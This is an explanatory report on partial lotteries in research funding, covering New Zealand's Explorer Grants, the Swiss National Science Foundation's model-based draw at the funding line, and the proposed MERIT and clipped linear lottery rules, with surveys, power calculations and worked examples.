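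The HRC may have lost little by not ranking the proposals it judged fundable. In *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015) studied the Marsden Fund, which supports basic research in New Zealand and also selects in two rounds. They found no systematic evidence that the panels' assessments of second-round proposals predicted later success. Those proposals had already passed one selection, so range restriction could explain part of the result, but an HRC panel ranking its fundable proposals would face the same difficulty.

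### What applicants thought of it

The HRC emailed a survey to 325 people who had applied between 2013 and 2019, and 126 (39%) replied. Of these, 63% found a draw acceptable for Explorer Grants, 25% found it unacceptable, and the rest were unsure. For other types of grant, only 40% found a draw acceptable and 37% found it unacceptable. Several respondents accepted the draw only if the proposals in it were of equal merit. Ten suggested that, if the HRC extended draws to other grants, it should fund outstanding applications directly and draw among the rest.

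Among respondents from the 2013 to 2018 rounds, 78% of winners accepted the draw, compared with 44% of those whom a panel had rejected. Winners were also much more likely to reply (61%, compared with 24% of those rejected by a panel). If all three groups had replied at the same rate and answered as their respondents did, support among these applicants would have been about 50% for Explorer Grants and 28% for other grants.

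The 2019 applicants are a better sample. The HRC surveyed them before they knew whether they had won, and 68% replied. Subtracting the earlier respondents from the totals shows that 37 of these 50 people (74%) accepted the draw for Explorer Grants, and 25 (50%) accepted it for other grants. However, they had not yet experienced losing, and only five people who had lost a draw took part in the survey. Three of those five accepted it for Explorer Grants, and none supported it for other grants.

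The survey has other weaknesses. The HRC ran it and HRC staff helped to write the paper, which may have made applicants more polite, although the replies were anonymous. Seven people answered twice, once in each survey group, and some respondents were recalling an application from five years before. Everyone in the sample had chosen to apply to a scheme that openly used a draw, so the survey missed researchers who disliked the idea enough not to apply.

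Even so, applicants seem less hostile to draws than some funders have been. When Barnett and his colleagues suggested a lottery to Australian funding agencies, one staff member replied, "It would make it look like we don't know what we're doing."

### Why applicants saved so little time

Supporters of lotteries had expected applicants to spend less time on proposals that might lose by chance. In the survey, 75% of respondents said the draw made no difference to the time they spent, 16% said they spent less and 5% said they spent more. The median estimate was ten days per application. Liu and colleagues suggest that applicants still worked hard because they had to persuade a panel before they could enter the draw. They also cite an Australian study in which shorter forms did not reduce the time applicants spent, perhaps because most of the work lies in developing the idea.

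An economic model supports the first explanation and suggests when a draw would save time. In Gross and Bergstrom's *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018), applicants to a partial lottery compete for a place in the pool instead of a grant. The more awards there are, the more a place is worth and the more effort applicants put into winning one. When money is short, applicants therefore put less effort into a lottery, whereas in an ordinary competition they work harder for the same chance of a grant. However, the projects funded through a lottery have a lower average scientific value.

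By this reasoning, Explorer Grants gave applicants little reason to put less work into their proposals. At the 2013 odds, a place in the pool was worth 3/17 of a NZ$150,000 grant, or about NZ$26,000. From 2014 to 2019 it was worth about NZ$115,000 on average, most of the value of a grant. To save applicants time, a funder would need to let many more proposals into the pool, including some that its panels now reject.

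The HRC's reviewers may have saved time even if applicants did not, because voting yes or no should be quicker than ranking. However, the survey did not cover reviewers.

### Winners and losers as an experiment

A grant's effect on a researcher is hard to measure because panels try to choose people who would do well anyway. If winners later publish more than losers, the money may have helped, or the panel may have picked the more productive applicants.

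Researchers often try to solve this by comparing people just above the funding line with people just below it. The two groups should be similar at first, but the comparison can still become misleading later. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes an analysis in which people who had narrowly missed a grant had more citation impact when they later applied again than those who had narrowly won one. The likely reason was that rejected researchers were more likely to reapply if their work had gone well, so the analysis tended to leave out those whose work had gone badly.

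A draw avoids these problems if the funder follows everyone in the pool from the day of the draw, including those who never apply again. Only luck separated winners from losers, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the grant.

Barnett was already following Explorer applicants for this purpose in 2016. Casadevall and Fang strongly suspected that going without funding would harm productivity, and they looked forward to the results from New Zealand (*Reply to “Funding by Lottery”*, 2016).

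Barnett and colleagues reported those results in their 2024 paper, *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, which followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers (95% credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received citations at 1.06 times the losers' rate (0.79 to 1.43). The data are therefore compatible with a grant cutting a researcher's publications by a third, raising them by almost 40%, or having no effect. Philip Clarke, who worked on the study, told HERC, his health economics centre at Oxford, that the results were "inconclusive" but an important proof of concept.

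A true effect could also be hard to detect in this scheme. The grants were small and did not cover the investigators' salaries. Losing applicants could reapply the next year or find money elsewhere, in which case the trial partly compared funded researchers with other funded researchers. A follow-up of 3.8 years leaves less than two years after the end of a two-year project. The number of papers is also not a natural measure of success for a scheme meant to find rare breakthroughs.

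The experiment also does not test whether a draw picks better or worse projects than a panel would. Winners and losers all went through the same process, so comparing them measures the effect of the money. To compare the two selection methods, a funder would have to choose some projects by draw and others by panel, then compare the two funded groups.

### How large an experiment would have to be

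Studies of grants awarded without a draw suggest that funding increases publications modestly. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* estimates that an NIH grant leads to about one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7% for standard research grants and 20% for postdoctoral fellowships. *The effect of public funding on research output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the Marsden study, found 6 to 15% more publications for funded teams.

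The New Zealand trial was too small to detect effects of this size. Judging by the width of its interval, it had a 90% chance of detecting an effect on publications only if funding raised them by about 80%. A trial needs four times as many people to halve the width of its interval. If later participants varied as much as the first 88 did, a trial would need almost 1,000 researchers to have the same chance of detecting a 20% increase, and about 7,000 for a 7% increase.

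The 2019 round put 24 proposals into the pool. If each counts as one researcher, rounds of that size would take 40 years to reach 1,000 researchers and almost 300 years to reach 7,000. The scheme does not seem to be growing fast enough to change this, since the Health Research Council of New Zealand more recently announced a round of 15 grants, the same number as in 2019. Rounds like those of 2016 and 2018 add even less, because their draws had no losers to compare with the winners.

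A trial comparing a draw with a panel would face similar difficulties. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, worked through an example based on a large British programme of health research. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in the benefit to patients, which they call a moderate effect. Each group needs roughly 21/d² projects, where d is the difference in standard deviations, so the trial would need 132 funded projects chosen by draw and 132 chosen by panel.

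Most applications fail, so the trial would need many more applications than funded projects. At a success rate of 20%, it would need 1,320. Stafford and colleagues imagined a funder with four panels that could together enter 180 applications a year, excluding those that were clearly fundable or clearly not. Allocating the grants would take 7.3 years, and the results for patients would arrive in about year 17. Detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many applications.

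The number of cases a study can draw on depends as much on the outcome it measures as on the size of the scheme. Stafford and colleagues describe a funding call with 100 applications, each with three investigators and four reviews, and money for ten awards. A study of applicants' opinions has 300 people to ask, a study of reviewers' consistency has 400 reviews, and a study of what the funded projects achieve has only ten cases.

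A funder can answer some questions about lotteries without holding one. To learn whether a draw would have chosen a more diverse group of winners, it can take the proposals its panel judged fundable, simulate thousands of draws and compare the results with the panel's actual choices. Stafford and colleagues call this a shadow experiment. It cannot show how unfunded projects would have turned out, or whether a draw would change who applies.

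For a small scheme like Explorer Grants, later research income may be a more practical outcome to measure than publications. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study without a draw, found that winning an award had no significant effect on papers or citations but a large effect on later income. The difference was 0.6 standard deviations for all research income and 1.2 for income from projects that the researcher led. By the formula above, a trial could detect the smaller difference with about 60 people in each group and the larger with about 15. The trial would have to exclude the original grant from later income, and a positive result would show only that winning one grant helps a researcher win others, not that the research improved.

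Another option is to combine several funders' draws. Clarke's group plans to continue its work with the British Academy, which awards its small grants by draw.

### The 2026 round and what comes next

The draw has hardly changed, but screening now has more requirements. The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) require a proposal to be likely to advance Māori health, as well as being transformative and viable. Liu and colleagues do not mention the Māori health criterion, which was already in force before 2026. Applicants write an extra page on it and up to 300 words on the likely impact of their research.

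In earlier rounds, three assessors voted independently online, and a proposal entered the pool automatically only if all three agreed that it met every criterion. The HRC either rejected the others or referred them to a committee meeting, where a majority was enough. For 2026 it dropped the meeting. Two of the three online votes now suffice, and applicants receive no feedback. There is evidence that discussion makes panel members agree more with each other but not with other panels, so the screening may be almost as accurate without the meeting. However, a committee can no longer rescue a proposal that loses the online vote.

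The grant is still NZ$150,000, but winners can now spend it on salaries and overheads. Under the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grants*, each researcher can now lead only one application, so nobody can improve their odds by leading several.

The scope of the scheme has narrowed too. The HRC now gives priority to research that improves health care, leads to commercial products, develops clinician-researchers or helps to meet government health targets. It withdraws applications for basic research on biological mechanisms unless they show a pathway to better health or a better health system. Early ideas often lack such a pathway, so some of the research that the scheme was meant to support may be excluded before any assessor votes on it.

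The HRC's governing council also makes the final funding decisions, and the guidelines allow it to consider government priorities and the balance of the HRC's investments. If it declined to fund a proposal that the draw had selected, the odds would no longer be equal, and luck would no longer be the only difference between winners and losers.

The University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* lists seven winners from that university in the 2026 round. One will test whether pharmacists can provide HIV-prevention drugs without a doctor's involvement, and another will study whether a type of immune cell drives endometriosis. The HRC's director of investments, quoted by the University of Otago, said many of the funded studies were developing treatments and technology that could make the health system more effective and efficient.

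The HRC may not control the scheme for much longer. New Zealand is moving most of its research funding decisions to a single body, Research Funding New Zealand, over about four years. MBIE, the ministry in charge of the reform, says in *A new funding strategy for the science system* that the new body will take over the HRC's role later, subject to further work, because the HRC operates under its own law. Existing contracts will continue, and there is no plan to suspend the HRC's funding rounds in the meantime. The ministry has not said whether the new body would keep the draw.

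## Switzerland: a draw only for proposals near the funding line

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main public research funder, uses a draw only to break ties near the funding line. It leaves less to chance in each competition than the HRC does, but allows a draw in far more competitions. Since 2022 it has used a statistical model to decide which proposals are too close to separate.

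### From a fellowship pilot to every scheme

The SNSF first tried a draw in Postdoc.Mobility, which funds young researchers for up to two years abroad. In the call text, *Postdoc.Mobility* (2019), it told applicants that it would draw lots to decide between a small share of equally good proposals, and that it would disclose this in rejection letters. Research Professional News dates the trial from 2018, but the call text describes the draw as new for August 2019.

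*Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021) analysed that call. Two panel members graded each of the 134 applications on a six-point scale. Based on those grades, the SNSF funded 37 and rejected 30 without discussion. The panels discussed the other 67 and sent only eight to the draw. Four of those eight won funding, out of 72 awards in total.

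The researchers also simulated a procedure that skipped the panel meeting and relied on the grades alone. Between 19 and 23 applications would have entered the draw, because averages of two or three grades often tie. The change would have saved about US$91,000 and 31 hours of meetings over the two calls of 2019. But the simulated decisions matched the panels' for only 64 to 73% of the 67 discussed applications, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

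Women also did slightly better when the panels met. The panels funded 29 of the 48 women who applied, and would have funded 25 if they had used only the grades from the same two panel members. Bieri and colleagues suggest that panels may have taken the shortage of women in some fields into account. A draw would remove any such deliberate preference, along with any unconscious bias.

Marco Bieri, who worked on the SNSF pilot, explained its purpose in an interview with Trentacosti (2021), *Using lotteries to allocate research funding*. Panels sometimes had to choose between proposals they could barely tell apart, and members might then rely on irrelevant criteria or give one criterion too much weight. Some panel members worried that a draw would damage the SNSF's reputation and did not belong in a system based on merit. Bieri replied that the SNSF did not intend to replace peer review, and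 that it drew lots only after a full scientific assessment and only for a few proposals.

Applicants asked a few technical questions but otherwise hardly reacted, and panel members grew more comfortable with the draw. In 2021 the SNSF made it an option in all its schemes. According to *Swiss funder draws lots to make grant decisions* (2021), the SNSF used lots to rank nine of 278 proposals that March. Staff write each proposal's number on a piece of paper, seal each paper in an opaque capsule and draw the capsules from a bowl one at a time while being filmed. The proposals are ranked in the order they are drawn.

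### Separating quality from strictness

In the pilot, each panel decided for itself which proposals were tied. Average grades help little with this, because a gap of a tenth of a grade may mean nothing. They can also mislead when a panel member has a conflict of interest and does not vote. Suppose three members grade one proposal 5, 5 and 4, and the third member sits out the vote on another, which gets 5 and 5. The averages are 4.67 and 5. But if the third member always grades about a point lower than the others, this difference is no reason to think the first proposal is worse.

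Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, proposed a model that corrects for this. It treats each grade as a sum of four parts:

yᵢⱼ = ȳ + θᵢ + λᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| yᵢⱼ | The grade that panel member j gives proposal i |
| ȳ | The average of all grades |
| θᵢ | How far the quality of proposal i lies above or below the average |
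| λᵢⱼ | How generous or strict member j is towards proposal i |
| νⱼ | Member j's usual generosity (positive) or strictness (negative), around which λᵢⱼ varies |
| εᵢⱼ | Random noise |
| τ_θ², τ_λ², σ² | The variances of θᵢ, of λᵢⱼ around νⱼ, and of εᵢⱼ |

The model is hierarchical, meaning it estimates the individual values and their spread together. It assumes that each part follows a normal distribution and, before using any grades, that about 95% of members have a usual bias of no more than one point in either direction. Each member grades a proposal only once, so the data cannot separate a member's particular reaction to that proposal from random noise. This does not affect the ranking, which depends only on θᵢ.

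The grades never reveal θᵢ exactly. The model instead produces a range of plausible values for it, some more probable than others. A computer draws thousands of sets of values from these ranges, and each set gives one possible ranking of the proposals. A proposal's expected rank is its average place across all these rankings. The same quantity can be written as

ERᵢ = 1 + Σ Pr(θₖ ≥ θᵢ),

where ERᵢ is the expected rank of proposal i, Pr means probability, and the sum runs over every other proposal k. A proposal that is certainly the best has an expected rank of 1. One with five rivals, each as likely as not to be better, has an expected rank of 3.5.

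The possible rankings also show how uncertain a proposal's place is. Its 50% credible interval covers the middle half of its ranks in them. If the budget covers x awards, the provisional funding line is the expected rank of the proposal in place x. The funder accepts proposals whose whole interval is better than the line and rejects those whose whole interval is worse. Proposals whose interval crosses the line enter a draw for the remaining awards. No draw is needed if only one proposal's interval crosses the line or the budget covers the whole group.

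### Six proposals and three awards

Suppose a panel has graded six proposals, including the biologist's, D, and the funder can pay for three. The computer produces 100 possible rankings (far fewer than in practice). The table shows, with invented numbers, how often each proposal came in each place.

| Proposal | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Expected rank | 50% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
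| A | 81 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 10 | 36 | 25 | 22 | 7 | 0 | 2.80 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| C | 6 | 27 | 32 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 3.06 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| D | 3 | 20 | 29 | 34 | 13 | 1 | 3.37 | 3 to 4 | 2 to 5 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 57 | 16 | 4.74 | 4 to 5 | 3 to 6 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 83 | 5.78 | 6 to 6 | 5 to 6 |

C has the third-best expected rank, 3.06, which sets the provisional funding line. Using 50% intervals, A is clearly above the line and wins an award, while E and F are clearly below it and lose. The intervals of B, C and D all contain 3.06, so these three enter a draw for the two remaining awards. D, the biologist's proposal, would have lost under a strict ranking but now has a two in three chance.

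An applicant's chance of funding depends on the interval width the funder chooses. With 90% intervals, E's interval would also cross the funding line, so four proposals would compete for two awards. E's chance would rise from zero to one half, and B's would fall from two thirds to one half, even though the grades were the same. With 20% intervals, only D's would cross the line, and the funder would pay for A, B and C without a draw.

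### The February 2020 fellowships

Heyard and colleagues tried the method on grades from the Postdoc.Mobility call of February 2020. Five panels received 181 applications. The SNSF had already sorted 102 of them into clear winners and clear losers, so the panels discussed the other 79, for which 32 awards were available. The table shows the model's recommendations for the discussed proposals.

| Panel | Applications | Discussed | Awards available | Funded directly | Entered the draw | Awards by lot |
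|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 23 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Social sciences | 38 | 18 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Biology | 35 | 18 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Medicine | 35 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Science and engineering | 50 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 181 | 79 | 32 | 28 | 8 | 4 |

Three panels needed no draw because the model estimated a clear enough gap between proposals at the funding line. Their members did not necessarily agree more than those of other panels. The humanities panel had an intraclass correlation of 0.33, barely above the 0.31 in science and engineering. The need for a draw also depends on whether several proposals happen to cluster at the funding line.

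All five fellowship panels had low reliability, with intraclass correlations between 0.31 and 0.50. The correlations were between 0.82 and 0.85 in four panels that graded all 353 proposals in a call for larger project grants. Much of the gap arises because the fellowship panels graded only the middle group, where proposals differed less in quality (range restriction). The variance in quality between proposals, τ_θ², was 0.13 to 0.18 in the fellowship panels and 1.13 in the project call.

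Nobody knows the right order of real proposals, so the researchers also tested the model on 500 simulated competitions, each with 50 proposals and a panel of ten. Ranking by average grade put proposals about 2.1 places from their true rank, compared with about 1.9 for the version of the model that the researchers recommend. The improvement is small, and the simulated panels' errors resembled those the model was built to correct.

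### How wide the interval should be

Heyard and colleagues call the 50% interval "a political choice", made to keep the draw small because lotteries are controversial. Statisticians more often use 90% or 95% intervals. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval is about 2.4 times as wide as a 50% one. If proposals were evenly spread around the funding line, using a 90% interval would enlarge the draw in roughly the same proportion, from eight to about 20 of the 79 proposals in the February 2020 call.

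The model's intervals reflect disagreement among the people who voted, but not disagreement between panels. As the mock NIH panels showed, a panel can reach a firm consensus that another panel would not share. Such a consensus will still produce narrow intervals and few draws.

### The procedure since 2022

The SNSF's research council decided to adopt the model for most schemes in 2022, according to Heyard, Ott and colleagues in *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias*. The council's president, Matthias Egger, helped develop the model. The same reform replaced the SNSF's various procedures with a single one, according to its announcement, *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*.

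In most schemes under the SNSF's *Evaluation procedure*, at least two outside reviewers first grade the proposal from 1 to 9. Two or more panel members then act as referees, judging how useful the outside reviews are and recommending a grade of their own. The panel discusses the proposal, then members vote electronically and see each other's grades only after everyone has voted. Panels may reject clearly weak proposals without discussion, but they should normally discuss at least half of all proposals, and any member can ask for a proposal to be discussed.

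The model then turns the votes into a ranking, and a committee of the research council sets the funding line to fit the budget. Because panel members vote before the committee sets the line, they cannot be sure which grade would lift a favoured proposal above it. If the line runs through a tied group, the committee may draw lots or fund none of the group. Applicants receive a written decision and usually learn which fifth of the ranking their proposal was in. They can appeal to a federal court within 30 days.

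The SNSF describes the tied proposals as "of exactly the same scientific quality", but the model shows only that the panel's votes do not place them clearly on either side of the line. How members vote also affects how many proposals count as tied. Under an SNSF factsheet, the panel chair can ask members to justify a grade that is three or more points from the nearest referee's recommendation. Members who would rather not explain themselves may stay close to the referees, which would narrow the intervals and shrink the pool without making the panel any better at judging proposals.

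### How many awards lots have settled

The best count comes from *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), which the SNSF commissioned from the consultancy CultureBase. It covers 55 rankings from the first two years of the new procedure. The panels discussed 3,137 proposals, about 250 of which entered a draw. Around 60% of those won, so draws decided roughly 150 awards, or 9% of all awards in these competitions.

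| Scheme and field | Proposals discussed | Share entering the draw | Share of the pool funded | Share of discussed winners chosen by lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project funding, life sciences | 774 | 11% | 70% | 14% |
| Project funding, natural sciences and engineering | 836 | 6% | 72% | 11% |
| Project funding, social sciences and humanities | 772 | 6% | 45% | 7% |
| Postdoc.Mobility, life sciences | 154 | 7% | 73% | 9% |
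| Postdoc.Mobility, natural sciences and engineering | 148 | 4% | 33% | 3% |
| Postdoc.Mobility, social sciences and humanities | 94 | 16% | 47% | 20% |
| Sinergia (interdisciplinary projects) | 144 | 5% | 57% | 6% |
| Health research at universities of applied sciences | 126 | 10% | 33% | 11% |
| Agora (science communication) | 52 | 17% | 33% | 12% |
| SOR4D (development research) | 37 | 0% | none entered | 0% |
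| All | 3,137 | 8% | 60% | 10% |

The true total is higher, because the count leaves out the pilot, schemes that evaluate proposals in two phases, and every draw since the evaluation. The earlier figure of 4.5% in Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress* is the share of project applications decided by lot, so it doesn't give a number of awards either. According to the SNSF's *Annual report 2025*, the foundation funded 2,400 new projects that year. If lots decided 9% of those too, they would account for more than 200 awards, though the schemes may differ too much for this to be more than a rough guide.

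These draws could also support a larger version of New Zealand's experiment. Egger said in 2021 that the SNSF would follow the careers of researchers who won and lost draws. The 55 rankings produced about 150 winners and 100 losers, compared with 88 researchers in the New Zealand trial. If their publication rates vary as much as the New Zealanders' did, a study of all 250 would have a 90% chance of detecting an increase of about 40% in those rates. Most studies of grants suggest a smaller effect.

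CultureBase also compared the SNSF's decisions with a simple ranking by average grade. Of the proposals that the new procedure funded directly, 99.8% would also have won under the simple ranking. The model mainly enlarged the draw. It sent 8.2% of discussed proposals to the draw, whereas only 1.3% would have tied exactly at the funding line under average grades. Most of the additional proposals would otherwise have won or lost on differences in average grade that are too small to be reliable under the model.

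A majority of applicants, reviewers and panel members supported a draw at the funding line if the SNSF ran it well, but many panel members thought too many proposals entered it. Several told the consultants that lots should settle 5 to 10% of awards, but believed the real figure could be 25 to 33%. CultureBase calls these worries largely unfounded, because the average lies within the range the members wanted. But panels differed widely. Thirteen of the 55 rankings had no draw, while in two fellowship rankings in the social sciences and humanities, 29% of discussed proposals entered one. Members of those two panels may have described their own experience accurately.

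Part of the difference comes from how tightly grades cluster. In one of the two fellowship rankings with the largest draws, 57% of proposals had an average grade within half a point of the funding line. In a project ranking where only 12% did, one proposal in 75 entered the draw. Panel members complained that colleagues used only the top of the nine-point scale, and 55% of all votes were a 7, 8 or 9. But the panels had often rejected the weakest proposals before voting, and in the fellowship scheme the SNSF can also fund the strongest without discussion, so the remaining proposals are bound to look similar.

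One panel member objected that when six or seven proposals overlap, there can be "a big difference" between the top and bottom halves of the group. An acceptable average does not resolve this objection. The worked example has the same problem on a smaller scale, since B has a better expected rank than D but both have a two in three chance of funding. A funder that fully trusted the model would gain nothing by drawing lots. The rule is also unstable, because a slight change in one grade can move a proposal into or out of the pool.

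## Two proposed rules for setting each proposal's odds

A group at Carnegie Mellon University has designed two rules that address the Swiss draw's equal odds and its instability. Goldberg and colleagues proposed the first, MERIT, in a 2025 paper. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) introduces the second, the clipped linear lottery. The 2025 paper also proves a result that weakens one common argument for using lotteries at all.

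### Why uncertainty alone does not justify a draw

Goldberg and colleagues proved that uncertainty about which proposals are better does not by itself justify a lottery if the funder can express that uncertainty as probabilities. Funders often give this uncertainty as their reason for drawing lots, but if a funder has a complete model of how true quality and reviewers' grades are related, and wants to maximise the expected value of what it funds, some choice without randomness will always do at least as well as the best lottery.

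The proof is short. Once the grades are in, the model gives every possible selection of winners an expected value. The number of possible selections is finite, so at least one has the highest expected value. A lottery picks among selections, so its own expected value is a weighted average of theirs, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. In symbols,

Σ q(s) E[u(s, θ) | y] ≤ max E[u(s, θ) | y],

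where y stands for the grades, θ for the true quality of the proposals, u(s, θ) for the value of selection s, and q(s) for the probability that the lottery picks s. The sum and the maximum both run over all selections. The result holds for any measure of value that depends only on which proposals win and how good they are, including one that rewards variety or penalises failures.

In the six-proposal example of the Swiss method, A came in the top three in 99 of the 100 possible rankings, B in 71, C in 65 and D in 52. A funder that wants as many of the true top three as possible would get 2.35 of them on average by funding A, B and C, but 2.24 by funding A and drawing two winners from B, C and D. If B, C and D had been equally likely to be in the top three, the two methods would have done equally well. More uncertainty reduces the loss from a draw, but never makes a draw better than choosing.

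The proposition does not refute funders' other reasons for using a lottery, because it treats the set of proposals as fixed and leaves out both reviewers' time and what a funder can learn by comparing winners with losers.

### MERIT: odds from ranges of quality

The proposition applies only to a funder that trusts its model, and Goldberg and colleagues doubt that many funders should. Statistical corrections for strict and lenient reviewers have often performed poorly in practice. Funders rarely know the true quality of past proposals, so they cannot check whether a model is right. The grading scale is also arbitrary, so the step from 4 to 5 may matter more or less than the step from 8 to 9. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921.

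MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k) therefore starts with an interval for each proposal, running from the lowest to the highest quality it might have, and makes no assumption about which values in between are more likely. If two intervals overlap, either proposal might be the better one. If one interval lies wholly above another, the funder treats the first proposal as better. Many rankings may fit these conclusions. MERIT chooses the odds that fund the most of the truly best proposals, on average over the draw, under whichever of these rankings is least favourable:

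maximise over p the minimum over σ of Σ pᵢ · 1{σ(i) ≤ k}.

Here pᵢ is proposal i's chance of funding, σ is a ranking that fits the intervals, and k is the number of awards. The term 1{σ(i) ≤ k} equals 1 if the ranking puts proposal i among the best k and 0 otherwise. The odds must add up to k.

Suppose a funder has one award and three proposals. Reviewers gave A grades from 6 to 9, B grades from 5 to 8, and C grades from 1 to 4. C's interval lies below the other two, so only A or B can be the best. If A's chance is p and B's is 1 − p, the funder supports the best proposal with probability p if A is best and 1 − p if B is best. The smaller of these two probabilities is largest when p is one half. Any chance given to C would reduce A's or B's, so A and B each get a one-half chance and C gets none.

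The guarantee applies only to the odds, so the funder may still back the wrong proposal after the draw. MERIT also ignores that A's interval is one point higher than B's at both ends. A funder that took this as slight evidence for A would be using probabilities, and the proposition implies that it should then fund A outright.

With more awards, MERIT can give different odds to proposals in the same pool. The table compares MERIT with the Swiss rule when six proposals compete for three awards, using the middle of each interval as the best estimate of quality.

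| Proposals | Interval | Odds under the Swiss rule | Odds under MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5 to 8 | 3/5 each | 3/4 each |
| Three | 2 to 9 | 3/5 each | 1/2 each |
| One | 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 |

The true top three might be the three proposals with wide intervals or, if those all turn out badly, the two with narrow intervals and the one at the bottom. The Swiss rule would fund 1.8 of the top three on average in the first case and 1.2 in the second. MERIT's odds give 1.5 in both. No rule can guarantee a higher average, because the two groups have no members in common and the odds add up to three. Several other sets of odds give the same guarantee, and the table shows one in which proposals with equal intervals have equal odds.

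MERIT must also satisfy a condition called ex post validity. If one proposal's interval lies entirely below another's, the funder may not support the lower one without supporting the higher one. A draw among all fundable proposals can break this condition, since a clearly better proposal may lose while a clearly worse one wins. The Swiss rule satisfies it because every interval in its pool contains the funding line, so all the intervals overlap and no proposal in the pool is clearly better than another.

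In simulations based on the Swiss statistical model, MERIT, the Swiss rule and a plain ranking by the model's estimates all selected about the same number of the best proposals. Under the least favourable ranking, MERIT selected a larger share of the top group than the Swiss rule, by up to 19 percentage points. MERIT maximises this worst-case share, so the result mainly shows how large the difference can be.

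The choice of interval may matter more to applicants than the choice of rule. Goldberg and colleagues applied both rules to 353 Swiss proposals from 2020. With intervals from the Swiss model, MERIT sent 3.4% of the proposals to a draw and the Swiss rule sent 3.7%. When the researchers widened the intervals by replacing each missing vote with the lowest and the highest possible grade, both rules sent 26.9% to a draw.

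If a funder simply uses each proposal's lowest and highest grades as the ends of its interval, every extra reviewer can widen the interval but never narrow it, so more reviewing leaves more to chance. If reviewers disagree so much that all the intervals overlap, MERIT gives every applicant the same odds.

### Jumps at the edge of the pool

When every proposal in the pool has equal odds, a small difference in score doesn't affect a proposal's chance unless it moves the proposal into or out of the pool, in which case the effect is large. Suppose eight proposals compete for two awards. One wins outright, and two others enter a draw for the second award with a chance of one half each. If one reviewer adds a point to a fourth proposal's grade and that puts it in the pool, its chance rises from zero to one third, and the other two proposals' chances fall from one half to one third.

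Under the Swiss rule, a small change in one proposal's evaluation can change every applicant's odds. Suppose ten proposals compete for three awards. The best three each have an estimated quality of 1 and an interval from 0 to 2, and the other seven have intervals from 0 to 0.99. The funding line is the third-best estimate, which is 1. The seven weaker intervals end just below it, so the best three win without a draw. If the third proposal's estimate falls to 0.99 and the top of its interval to 1.98, the line drops to 0.99, all ten intervals contain it, and every proposal has a 3 in 10 chance. MERIT would draw among all ten in both cases, because their intervals overlap.

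Adding an award can also lower a proposal's odds. Suppose that either of two proposals could be the best. With one award, both MERIT and the Swiss rule may give each of them a chance of one half. With two awards, the first may be certain to belong in the top two, while the second competes for the other place with two proposals that had no chance before, so its odds fall to one third. In the Swiss data from 2020, raising the number of awards from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' odds under the Swiss rule from 0.75 to 0.524. Goldberg and colleagues proved that no rule can always give the best worst-case guarantee and also avoid this effect.

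In 2026 Goldberg and colleagues measured how much one review can change the odds. They used the 353 Swiss proposals and the accepted papers from two machine-learning conferences (3,710 from ICLR 2025 and 4,034 from NeurIPS 2024). For the conferences, they simulated a draw for talk slots. They built each interval by leaving out one reviewer at a time and recording how far the average grade moved. They then tried every possible one-point change to a single review and kept the one that shifted the odds most overall. The table shows the largest change in any proposal's or paper's chance of selection.

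| Reviews | Rule | 10% selected | 33% selected | 50% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Swiss | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| ICLR 2025 | MERIT | 0.31 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | Swiss | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | MERIT | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Swiss proposals | Swiss | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Swiss proposals | MERIT | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

In 17 of the 18 cases, a one-point change in one reviewer's score could change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 0.3. These are the worst cases the computer found, and a one-point change for a proposal far from the funding line would usually have no effect. The intervals also differ from those the Swiss National Science Foundation uses, so its real draws may be more or less stable than the table indicates.

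Ordinary ranking is no more stable for the proposal whose grade changes, since one point can turn certain rejection into a certain award. But that change displaces only one other proposal in a ranking, while in a draw it can alter the odds of many. The published figures imply that with half of the NeurIPS papers selected, changing one review under MERIT moved the equivalent of about 100 of roughly 2,000 places from some papers to others. One possible reason is that many sets of odds give the same guarantee, so a small change in the data can lead the computer to choose a very different set.

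### The clipped linear lottery: odds that rise with the score

The clipped linear lottery removes the jumps by letting the odds rise in a straight line with the score. It cuts the line off at 0 and 1, because a chance cannot be lower or higher than that:

pᵢ = min{1, max{0, w·uᵢ + b}}.

Here uᵢ is proposal i's score on a scale from 0 to 1, usually its average grade. The funder chooses the slope w, which sets how fast the odds rise with the score. The intercept b moves the whole line up or down so that the odds add up to the number of awards.

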